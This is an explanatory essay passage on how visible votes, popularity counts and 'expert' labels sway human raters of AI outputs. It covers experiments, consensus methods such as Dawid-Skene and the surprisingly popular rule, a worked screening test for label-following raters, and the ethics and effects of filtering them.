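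Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability by taking its share of all downloads in each world and averaging the differences between every pair of worlds. For example, if a song had 2%, 3% and 7% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 1, 5 and 4 percentage points, which average 3.3. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured the gap between the halves.

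The worlds differed more than the two halves of the independent group did, and downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In a second experiment, the researchers sorted the songs by downloads, and both effects grew. But sorting put popular songs at the top of the page, where people may have clicked on them regardless of the counts. In both experiments, the counts could also have influenced which songs people played rather than what they thought of the songs they heard.

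### One planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested a smaller intervention on a working website where readers could vote comments on news stories up or down, much as they can on Reddit. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some comments a random first vote, positive or negative, and left others alone for comparison.

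*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that a planted up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely, which would raise the share of readers voting a comment up from, for example, 5% to about 6.6%. The planted up-vote also raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. After a planted down-vote, some readers also voted the comment down and others corrected the vote, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

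The planted up-vote might have attracted readers who vote positively anyway, or it might have changed how people voted. The researchers observed the same users many times, including when they didn't vote. They found that the proportion of up-votes rose within some groups of users, with little sign that the planted votes attracted a different type of voter. Taylor calls this "opinion change", but the votes can't show whether readers came to like the comment more or just went along with the earlier vote.

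### Which findings apply to rating AI outputs

The comment experiment is the closest match, because strangers judged short texts and saw only a score. It applies most directly to public pages that show a running count of votes on a chatbot's answer. The 32% figure shouldn't be applied to paid rating, because readers of the site could ignore any comment, while paid raters must judge every item they receive.

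Asch's results for spoken answers are more relevant to raters who discuss cases in a call or a shared chat, as OpenAI's did in 2020. A rater who works alone more closely resembles the 14 students who wrote their answers, with the client in the experimenter's place. This rater doesn't have to contradict a room full of people, which should reduce normative influence. But ranking two decent answers about a tenant's deposit is harder than comparing Asch's lines, which leaves more room for informational influence.

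The music market's runaway hits are the result least likely to carry over to ratings of AI outputs, because a rater who has to read both answers can't skip the unpopular one. A developer could still use the design by splitting raters into several groups, showing each group only its own votes, and keeping one group that sees no votes.

### Helpfulness percentages beside AI answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people other users' supposed verdicts on AI-written text. The full experiment ran in March and April 2024 with 4,927 participants in the United States. Each read Google AI search's answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

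For 857 participants, each answer ended with a statement that a certain percentage of users had found AI-generated information on the topic helpful. The researchers made up the percentage, choosing at random for each answer whether it would be positive (65% to 95%) or negative (5% to 35%). Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed that the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy.

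The same people trusted answers shown with a low percentage less than answers shown with a high one. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the nine topics, all except immigration and healthcare. The percentages were random and contained no information about quality, so the difference is a label effect. Participants learned that the percentages were random only afterwards, so relying on them could still be reasonable.

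The experiment has several limits as evidence about rating. It compared high percentages with low ones, so it doesn't show how much either changes trust compared with no percentage. Each participant could see both kinds during the session, which may have revealed the experiment's purpose, and the researchers had warned everyone that some information might be fictitious. Participants also judged one answer at a time, so the results don't show how often the percentages would have changed a choice between two answers.

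*Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026), a smaller study, tested a chatbot for people who write code. Its 28 participants ranked several ways of getting help by reliability. One version of the chatbot showed previews of related posts from Kaggle, an online community for data scientists, along with social features such as view counts. All 28 ranked this version first or second, and the researchers report that it seemed more reliable than a version that gave identical answers without these additions. The posts also let people check the answers, so the higher ranking isn't necessarily deference. One participant opened a post with 798 views, compared it with the chatbot's answer and improved his own work.

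Two papers apply these designs to AI models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the parallel worlds of the music market with language models making the choices. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a control that would also suit human raters. A model answers a question, then answers it again after seeing other responses. In one condition these appear as plain "candidate answer text", and in another as the views of six named people, one of whom sometimes has a title such as "research director". The difference between the two conditions would measure how much of the influence on human raters comes from who gave the responses rather than from their content.

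### How conformity shows up in the data

With an independent group for comparison, conformity leaves three statistical signs.

The first is excess agreement. Suppose two answers are equally good. Two raters who work separately will agree half the time. If the second rater sees the first one's choice, and seeing it raises that answer's score by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, they will agree 73% of the time.

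Scores also become less spread out. Suppose raters see the average score so far and move part of the way towards it:

score given = (1 − w) × own score + w × average shown

Here w is the weight a rater gives to the average. If everyone sees the same average and uses the same w, the standard deviation of their scores is multiplied by 1 − w. If the standard deviation is 20 points in the independent group and 15 in the group that saw the average, w is about 0.25.

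Rating categories can disappear in the same way when people rate as a group. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people, first alone and then as a group. Half of them marked certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic" when working alone. The group labelled all of these sentences "explicitly anti-autistic". The annotators also said they felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others. They may also have learned something from the discussion, so the narrower range of labels doesn't prove that they deferred.

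The third sign is that the result depends on the order of the ratings. Suppose the first score is 2 points too high by accident. Without social influence, that error adds 0.02 points to the average of 100 scores. If each later rater gives equal weight to their own view and the average so far, the error shrinks much more slowly, and the expected error after 100 scores is still about 0.23 points.

The error might not disappear at all if the weight varies. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, let the weight depend on both the rater's own opinion and the average on display. In their model, the average can settle at more than one level, and the early scores may determine which one. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real ratings behave this way.

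Researchers can detect the third sign by comparing parallel groups. If 50 independent raters per group compare two equally good answers, the share choosing A will vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A standard deviation of 20 points would mean that raters within each group were not choosing independently. The cause could be the votes they saw, but it could also be a shared trainer or a conversation during a break.

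### Why agreement isn't enough

Without an independent group for comparison, high agreement doesn't show whether raters judged the answers or followed the current favourite. Suppose two raters each find the better answer 95% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. Now suppose two other raters don't read the answers, but each independently clicks on the current favourite 95% of the time. They also agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa doesn't separate the two pairs, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for a shared influence. If the better answer and the favourite are each equally likely to be A or B, kappa is 0.81 for both pairs.

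Low agreement doesn't prove independence either. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared annotators from different social groups. Some disagreed often without leaning towards harsher or milder labels overall. In other cases, kappa was above 0.75 despite a strong bias, because the bias appeared on only a few items. Likewise, a deferential rater might follow the votes only on close comparisons and agree with everyone on the rest for good reasons.

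Comparing votes with experts' judgements, as Chiang and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena, doesn't reveal conformity if the experts have seen the votes too.

### A consensus that follows the label

Many projects combine several raters' answers without knowing which are right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a classic method that estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together. Dawid and Skene had in mind doctors who question the same patient and record different answers.

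In a simple version with two possible answers, each rater has a single accuracy, the chance of giving the right answer. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the rater matches that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

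When a rater with accuracy a chooses an answer, the odds of that answer are multiplied by a / (1 − a). Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy chooses A and two raters with 60% accuracy choose B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. The method chooses A with 80% confidence, although the majority chose B.

This works if the raters' errors are independent given the right answer. Conformity breaks that assumption. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is better and one is labelled "expert", and the labelled answer is the better one in 50 of the pairs. Three raters always choose the labelled answer. The other two ignore the label and independently choose the better answer 80% of the time.

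The three followers form a majority on every pair, so the first guess at the truth is always the labelled answer. The followers match it on all 100 pairs. Each independent rater matches it on 50: 40 of the 50 pairs where the label is on the better answer, and 10 of the 50 where it is on the worse one.

| Raters | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three who follow the label | 50% | 100% |
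| Two who judge the text | 80% | 50% |

The next round can't correct this. The independent raters have an estimated accuracy of 50%, so their ratings multiply the odds by 1 and have no effect, and the final consensus matches the label on all 100 pairs. A company that dropped its least accurate raters would dismiss the only two who read the answers. Yet when those two agree, which happens on about 68 of the pairs, they are right 94% of the time.

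A better starting guess wouldn't correct the method's result. If the three followers guessed independently at random, they would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs. They agree on all 100, so under the method's assumptions, high accuracy is by far the best explanation. More data of the same kind would make the wrong result look more certain.

A more informative label doesn't remove the problem. If the label were on the better answer 70% of the time, the independent raters would match it 62% of the time. They would still look far worse than the followers, despite being more accurate (80% compared with 70%). A visible vote count can cause the same problem if three of the five raters always choose the answer with the most votes so far.

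Errors that raters share are also a problem for newer methods. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. In its simulations, shared errors affect this test less than they affect rival tests, but the paper calls such errors "a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations". A developer who recorded which answer carried the label can include the label in the statistical model as a separate influence on each choice, provided that the worse answer sometimes carried it.

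### Asking raters to predict the others

Another approach collects extra information from the raters. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed asking people two things: their own answer, and what share of people will give each answer. The aim was to reward honesty on questions where nobody can check the answer. A person who chose answer k receives the score

log(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j log(y_j / x_j)

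In this formula, x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the share this person predicted, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The first part is positive if the person's answer was more common than people predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one. The positive number α sets how much the predictions count.

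The first part relies on the fact that people usually treat their own opinion as a hint about other people's. Someone who prefers answer B will expect B to be more common than someone who prefers A would. She should therefore think that the group underestimates B, and that choosing B gives her the best chance of a surprisingly common answer. Prelec showed that honesty maximises a person's expected score if everyone else is honest and certain assumptions hold.

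Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and A is labelled "expert". Sixty choose A and predict that 80% of raters will do so. Forty choose B and predict that 70% will choose A. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the scores are:

| | Raters who chose A | Raters who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for their own answer | −0.23 | 0.53 |
| Score for their prediction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Total | −0.34 | 0.51 |

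The raters who chose B do better, because B was more common than people expected.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions to pick an answer rather than to pay people. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share exceeds its average predicted share. In the example, raters predicted on average that 76% would choose A and 24% would choose B, but 60% chose A and 40% chose B. The rule therefore selects B, even though most raters chose A.

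The best-known example of the rule is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than people predict, so the rule selects it. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

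It could also help with the five raters above. Suppose they predict on average that 86% of raters will choose the labelled answer. The three followers all vote for that answer, so it gets 60%, 80% or 100% of the votes, and only 100% exceeds the prediction. The rule therefore selects the labelled answer only when both independent raters choose it too. It is right on 96% of the pairs where the label is on the worse answer and 64% of the pairs where the label is on the better one. Overall, it is right on 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for the majority vote.

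But the raters must know that others follow the label. If they predicted that only 55% would choose the labelled answer, its actual share would always exceed the prediction, and the rule would select it every time.

### Objections to using predictions

Prelec's payment discourages raters from reporting preferences they don't hold, which may reduce attempts to please the client. But it gives them no reason to change a sincere opinion that comes from the label, so their ratings can be honest without being independent.

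The surprisingly popular rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose one of two answers contains an obvious error, and 95% of raters recognise it, but people had predicted that 98% would. The answer without the error is then less popular than expected, so the rule selects the faulty one. Small mistakes in prediction matter most on easy items, where a majority vote would have worked well. On questions of taste there may be no right answer to recover, in which case an unexpectedly large minority is not evidence that the minority is right.

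Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Honesty is one of several stable patterns of behaviour under his scoring rule, so raters who can communicate might coordinate on another. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) presents a version for small groups that still relies on shared starting beliefs.

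Few raters could work out from the formula that honest answers score best, so most would have to trust the client on this. Asking raters to predict other people's answers also takes extra time and draws attention to those people's opinions, so raters should commit to their own answer first. The page must hide the votes until a rater has given both answers, because a rater who has seen that 42 of 50 people chose A can enter 84% as the prediction.

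## A worked test of individual raters

The experiments with labels and visible votes measured groups. Haverals and Martin's participants made only five choices each, too few to tell which of them had followed Queneau's name. Judging a single rater takes a longer test. This section works through an illustrative one that borrows from published experiments but uses invented raters.

### Tossing a coin for the label

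The rater judges a series of answer pairs and sees each pair once. For every pair, the screener tosses a coin to decide which answer to label "expert", and tosses again to decide which to show first. The screener then counts how often the rater picks the labelled answer.

A rater who ignores the label will pick the labelled answer half the time on average, however good or bad the answers are. Suppose such a rater has a 90% chance of preferring Answer A, the long reply to the tenant. The rater will pick the labelled answer 90% of the time if the label is on A and 10% of the time if it is on B. The coin flip makes these cases equally likely, so the average is 50%. A rater who always clicks on the left also averages 50%. Unlike golden questions, the test therefore doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

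Suppose a rater picks the labelled answer in 28 of 40 pairs. If the rater ignores labels, this is like getting 28 heads in 40 tosses, and the chance of at least that many is

P(28 or more) = [C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40)] / 2^40 ≈ 0.0083

where C(40,28) is the number of ways to choose 28 pairs out of 40. A count of 12 or fewer would be just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.017. That is decent evidence that the label affects this rater, but it says little about how much. A true rate anywhere between about 55% and 82% would fit the result.

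A rater who clicks at random also passes, because they pick the labelled answer half the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model careless raters as people who sometimes choose at random instead of judging, and propose checking raters for self-consistency. The label test would have to run alongside such a check, because each detects a problem the other misses.

### How many pairs one rater needs

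If a rater's true chance of picking the labelled answer is p, the usual approximation for the number of pairs is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of wrongly suspecting a rater who ignores labels at 5%, counting both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rater whose ratings depend on them.

The label effect in the Queneau experiment gives a realistic value for p. Participants picked the passage labelled as Queneau's 52.2% of the time when the label was true and 61.5% when it was false. Assigning the labels by coin flip would make the two cases equally likely, so an average participant would pick the labelled passage about 56.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task had a larger label effect, and the same calculation gives 66.6%.

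| Rater | Picks the labelled text | Pairs needed | Chance of picking it in at least 31 of 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores labels | 50% | | 2.0% |
| Average participant, Queneau experiment | 56.9% | 416 | 13.2% |
| Average worker, rephrasing task | 66.6% | 69 | 60.4% |
| Strong follower (invented) | 70% | 47 | 78.0% |

People who saw labels in the Queneau experiment took about 92 seconds per choice. At that speed, 47 pairs take a little over an hour, while 416 take almost 11 hours. Few companies would pay for 11 hours of testing per rater, so in practice a single-rater test can find strong followers but not people with ordinary deference.

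A test with 47 pairs is enough only if the two answers in each pair are close in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, if a rater picks the labelled answer 70% of the time when the answers are equally good, the label adds about 0.85 points to an answer's score. If one answer in every pair is 2 points better than the other, the same rater picks the labelled answer only 59% of the time, and the screener needs about 227 pairs. Screeners should choose pairs on which other raters split roughly evenly when they see no labels.

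### Screening 200 raters

Suppose a company gives the 47-pair test to 200 raters and flags anyone who picks the labelled answer at least 31 times. Twenty of the raters are strong followers, who have a 70% chance of picking the labelled answer in each pair. The test flags about 16 of them (20 × 0.780 = 15.6).

The usefulness of the result depends on the other 180 raters. If they ignore labels, the test flags about 4 of them (180 × 0.020 = 3.6), and roughly four in five flagged raters are strong followers. If they instead share the average effect from the Queneau experiment, the test flags about 24 of them (180 × 0.132 = 23.8). The company then has about 39 flagged raters, most of whom are no more deferential than their colleagues.

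The company can tell which situation it is in from the whole group's judgements, but not from one flagged rater. The labelled answer would win about 52% of the 9,400 judgements in the first case and 58% in the second. The company should check this overall percentage before acting on individual raters.

A second test of 47 new pairs, given only to flagged raters, would help somewhat. In the second case, it would again flag about 12 of the 20 strong followers and 3 of the ordinary raters, so the company would miss the other 8 strong followers. The company could instead lengthen the test and raise the cutoff. Distinguishing a 70% rater from a 56.9% rater with the same error rates as before takes about 107 pairs and a cutoff of 71.

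The cutoff also flags only raters who pick the labelled answer too often. A rater who picks it in 16 of 47 pairs may be avoiding it out of suspicion, and so would not be judging the text alone either.

### A label term for each rater

Counting how often a rater picks the labelled output ignores how much better one output is than the other. Suppose everyone else finds A 2 points better than B. Picking A when it carries the label is not unusual, but a rater who ignores labels would pick B only 12% of the time, so picking B when it carries the label is stronger evidence that the label influenced the rater. The simple test counts both choices equally, while a statistical model can give the second one more weight.

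The Bradley-Terry formula needs two additions for this. For rater k comparing A with B:

log-odds of picking A = s_A − s_B + λ_k L + b_k O

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. The symbols mean:

- s_A and s_B are the quality scores of the two answers, which all raters share.
- λ_k is rater k's label sensitivity, the number of points the label adds to an answer. It is 0 for someone who ignores labels and negative for someone who avoids them.
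- L is +1 if the label is on A, −1 if it is on B, and 0 if there is no label.
- b_k is rater k's leaning towards whichever answer appears first, and is negative if the rater leans towards the second.
- O is +1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second.

The position term matters because people also slightly favour one position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer among human raters. Better models may have written more of the second answers, or the answer that people read last may have made a stronger impression. If a screener always put the label on the second answer, a preference for that position would look like deference.

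In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula for AI judges, with a position term but no label term, and give each judge its own quality scores. They also derive a condition for when the data can separate position from quality, and the same condition applies to labels. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the label is on the first answer each time. When the three comparisons are added together, the quality differences cancel and 3λ_k remains, so the label's effect can be estimated. If A instead has the label in both of its comparisons, and neither answer has it when B is compared with C, the label terms cancel too, and no amount of such data can show whether raters pick A for its quality or for its label. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to take some of the pairs and put the label on one answer for some raters and on the other answer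 for others.

### Pulling noisy estimates towards the group

With 40 pairs per rater, the separate estimates of λ_k are noisy, and the most extreme ones will often belong to raters who were merely unlucky. The usual remedy is to assume that the raters' sensitivities follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and to estimate μ and τ together with everything else. Each rater's estimate then moves towards the mean, approximately as follows:

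adjusted λ_k = μ + [τ² / (τ² + e_k²)] × (raw λ_k − μ)

Here e_k is the standard error of the rater's raw estimate. Suppose μ is 0.28 and τ is 0.3. The rater who picked the labelled answer in 28 of 40 evenly matched pairs has a raw λ of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.35. The adjusted λ is 0.52, which corresponds to picking the labelled answer 63% of the time instead of 70%. If the rater had picked it in 280 of 400 pairs, the adjusted rate would be 69%, because the larger sample gives the rater's own record more weight than the group's.

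The value of μ in this example comes from the Queneau experiment, but τ is invented, because that experiment can't show how much individuals differ.

Researchers already use parts of this model. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a set of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, describes a Bradley-Terry model with parameters for each annotator, which the researchers chose to reduce overfitting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a rater-specific parameter θ_k to the ranking of models on Chatbot Arena:

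P(rater k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ_k(R_i − R_j))

R_i and R_j are the models' scores. A high θ_k means the rater's votes follow the overall ranking closely, and a negative one means they tend to go against it. The researchers suggest warning or excluding raters with a negative or very low θ_k and rewarding the others in proportion to their θ_k.

Their experiment also shows that a public website rarely has enough data on one person. The dataset held 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses. After the researchers removed everyone with fewer than 50 votes, 42 people remained, with about 103 votes each.

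When the researchers corrupted some raters' votes, for example by reversing them, the method identified those raters with a score of at least 90% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But θ_k measures agreement with the ranking, as they acknowledge, so it can't replace λ_k.

### Raters who notice

Raters may notice the manipulation if a test reuses the same label dozens of times. Haverals and Martin kept each participant in a single condition to prevent this. A single-rater test can't do that, because the same person has to see the label on both good and bad answers. Showing each pair only once at least keeps the rater from seeing the "expert" label move from one answer to the other.

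The rater may still notice that the experts have started to recommend poor answers. Someone who had good reason to trust the label will then stop following it, and the test will understate how much they defer in ordinary work. Mixing the test pairs into ordinary work makes this less likely. If the label marks the better answer 90% of the time in ordinary work and one pair in ten is a test pair, the label is still right 86% of the time overall, but the rater must judge 470 pairs to complete a test of 47. If ordinary work has no labels, suddenly adding expert labels would raise suspicion, though the company then has little reason to run the test.

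The published designs that expose one person to more than one version have the same weakness. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants each read four texts and rated their impressions of the fictitious author. After each text, they learned what percentage of it an AI had supposedly generated or edited, and answered the same questions again. This measures how one reader's impressions change, but the reader can easily guess that the researchers expect a change, which is Orne's old objection to asking twice. Four texts are also far too few to classify anyone. Sun and colleagues' health experiment is closer to the test described here because it showed each person both labels on different answers, but each person saw only 12 answers.

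Afterwards, the screener should ask raters what the labels said, as Festor and colleagues did. The screener should keep raters who remember wrongly, whom Festor and colleagues excluded, and record their answers, because a rater who didn't notice a small grey "expert" label may still follow a large green one.

### Consent and debriefing

The test deceives the people who take it, because a coin flip rather than an expert decides where each label goes. Academic researchers have established ways to handle such deception. Princeton's review board approved Haverals and Martin's experiment, and every participant gave informed consent. Festor and colleagues also obtained consent, and they debriefed all participants.

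Their participants earned £1 for a task that typically took nine minutes. A contractor who fails a screening test could lose a job, which makes consent more important. It also makes consent less free, because a contractor who refuses the test may lose the job too. A company could at least tell raters when it hires them that some items will contain misleading information about sources, without saying which. It should also tell them what the results can be used for. The warning will make some raters more suspicious of labels, so the test will miss some deference, but that seems better than deceiving employees without their agreement.

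Debriefing should tell raters which labels were false, particularly where the answers concerned medicine or law and a rater might have believed one. It should also give flagged raters their results and a chance to respond. A rater who followed the "expert" label because it had been right nine times in ten acted sensibly, and may only need to hear that the client wants judgements of the text. However, a debriefed rater can't take the same test again without knowing about the false labels, and 200 colleagues will probably talk to one another.

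The screener could avoid most false statements by collecting pairs on which two real experts disagreed and tossing a coin to decide whose choice to display. The label "An expert preferred this answer" would then always be true, although it omits the other expert's disagreement. Such pairs also tend to be closely matched, which the test requires. The screener should still tell raters about the omission afterwards.

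### A score belongs to one task

The cutoff of 31 out of 47 would be unsuitable for some tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task, an average worker would reach it about 60% of the time, so a company would flag most of its workforce. With text messages, the company might flag hardly anyone. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that labels mentioning AI assistance had no statistically significant effect, though average ratings of tone, clarity and intent were slightly lower with them.

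It is harder to tell whether the effect also varies between items of the same type. Haverals and Martin's results ranged widely across styles, but chance could explain most of that. *Know Your Author* found no sign that the effect of labels differed between its stories, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

None of this shows whether the same people follow labels in every task. A rater might be right to trust an "expert" label on tenancy law and to ignore it on poetry. Until somebody tests the same raters on several tasks, a screener should use pairs from the work the rater will do and compare the rater with others who took the same test. The model above makes this comparison by estimating μ separately for each task.

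### Excluding raters or hiding the label

How much dismissing the flagged raters would achieve depends on the other 180. The table shows the average label effect among the remaining raters, assuming they respond to labels in ordinary work as they did in the test.

| What the company does | If the other 180 ignore labels | If the other 180 share the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 points | 16.3 points |
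| Excludes flagged raters | 1.0 points | 14.4 points |
| Hides the label from everyone | 0 points | 0 points |

Exclusion removes three quarters of the label effect in the first case and about an eighth in the second. In the second case, the company also loses a fifth of its raters. If nobody replaces them, the standard errors of all its results grow by about 12%. The excluded raters may also be of a particular kind, such as people who know little about law and sensibly trust those who do.

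Hiding the label takes almost no effort, involves no deception and means the company doesn't have to judge individual raters. It is the better choice whenever the rater doesn't need the label. It can't correct ratings already given with labels in view, and it doesn't stop raters from guessing what the client wants or recognising a model's style. Some tasks also require raters to know the source. For example, they have to see a court's name to check whether it said what an answer claims.

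For these cases, and for old data that record which answer carried the label, the label term is more useful than exclusion. The model uses every rating to estimate the quality scores s_A and s_B as if there had been no label. Randomising the label and averaging the results doesn't give quite the same result, as Cai and colleagues show for position. In the tenant example, raters chose A 40% of the time with balanced labels and 38% of the time without labels, and stronger labels would move the figure closer to 50%.

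Companies can also weight individual comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded choice matches the direction of the true preference. A weight of 1 treats the choice as certainly correct, 0.5 makes it uninformative, and anything lower makes it evidence for the other answer. In principle, this works well for deference. When a strong follower picks the labelled answer, the choice should get a weight near 0.5, but when the same person rejects it, the choice is unusually informative. However, the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from that assumption, so if most raters followed the label, it would treat the choices of the few who didn't as unreliable.

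Paying raters by score is a gentler alternative to dismissal. In theory, pay that rises steadily with the score works better than a bonus at a cutoff. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract, where the company observes quality directly. When the company checks 200 items per rater instead of 50, the shortfall from that ideal drops to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to about 43% with a cutoff. Their analysis concerns effort, though. A label test would be a poor basis for pay, because a rater who knew about it could earn the full amount by picking the labelled answer every other time without reading anything.

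### Does filtering improve models or rankings?

Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering improves a reward model. They discuss the objection that a Bradley-Terry model with parameters for each rater could account for the inconsistencies they found. They reply that raters without an opinion need different treatment from raters swayed by the wording, and that adding parameters to one noise model doesn't provide it. The objection is stronger for labels shown to raters, because the screener knows exactly which label each rater saw and can give it its own term in the model.

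The most direct evidence on weighting comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimated each rater's reliability with a version of Dawid and Skene's method, used it to infer the preferred answer in each pair, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They then trained two language models on the pairs without a separate reward model. One dataset contained 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The other didn't identify raters, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the record as a separate rater.

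Across the two datasets, two language models and three training methods, 32 of 36 benchmark results improved and 4 got worse. The researchers mark 15 of the improvements as statistically significant. With one common training method, a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident raised it only to 45.2%, about half the gain.

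The gain may not come mainly from knowing which raters to trust. The method classed 29% of the pairs in the first dataset as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so the models trained on clearer cases. Very low reliability scores also belonged mostly to raters who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, which is the problem that pulling estimates towards the group addresses. If the raters had seen labels, the method could have given more weight to those who followed them, as Dawid and Skene's method can.

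*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) studies reward models and reports that weighting the training data helps in a variety of settings. But it weights the data, not the people who produced it, so it doesn't answer the question that Ghafouri and colleagues leave open.

Excluding raters can change a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes with the most influence on the order of models. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, was enough to change which model came first. A company that excludes raters for following labels would rarely remove exactly those votes. Still, excluding a fifth of the raters removes thousands of times as many votes, and where the top models are nearly tied, the cutoff may determine which one comes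 first. Anyone who publishes a ranking after such a filter should publish the unfiltered one beside it. A change in order doesn't show that the filtered ranking is more accurate. To test that, researchers could compare both rankings with one from new raters who never saw a label.
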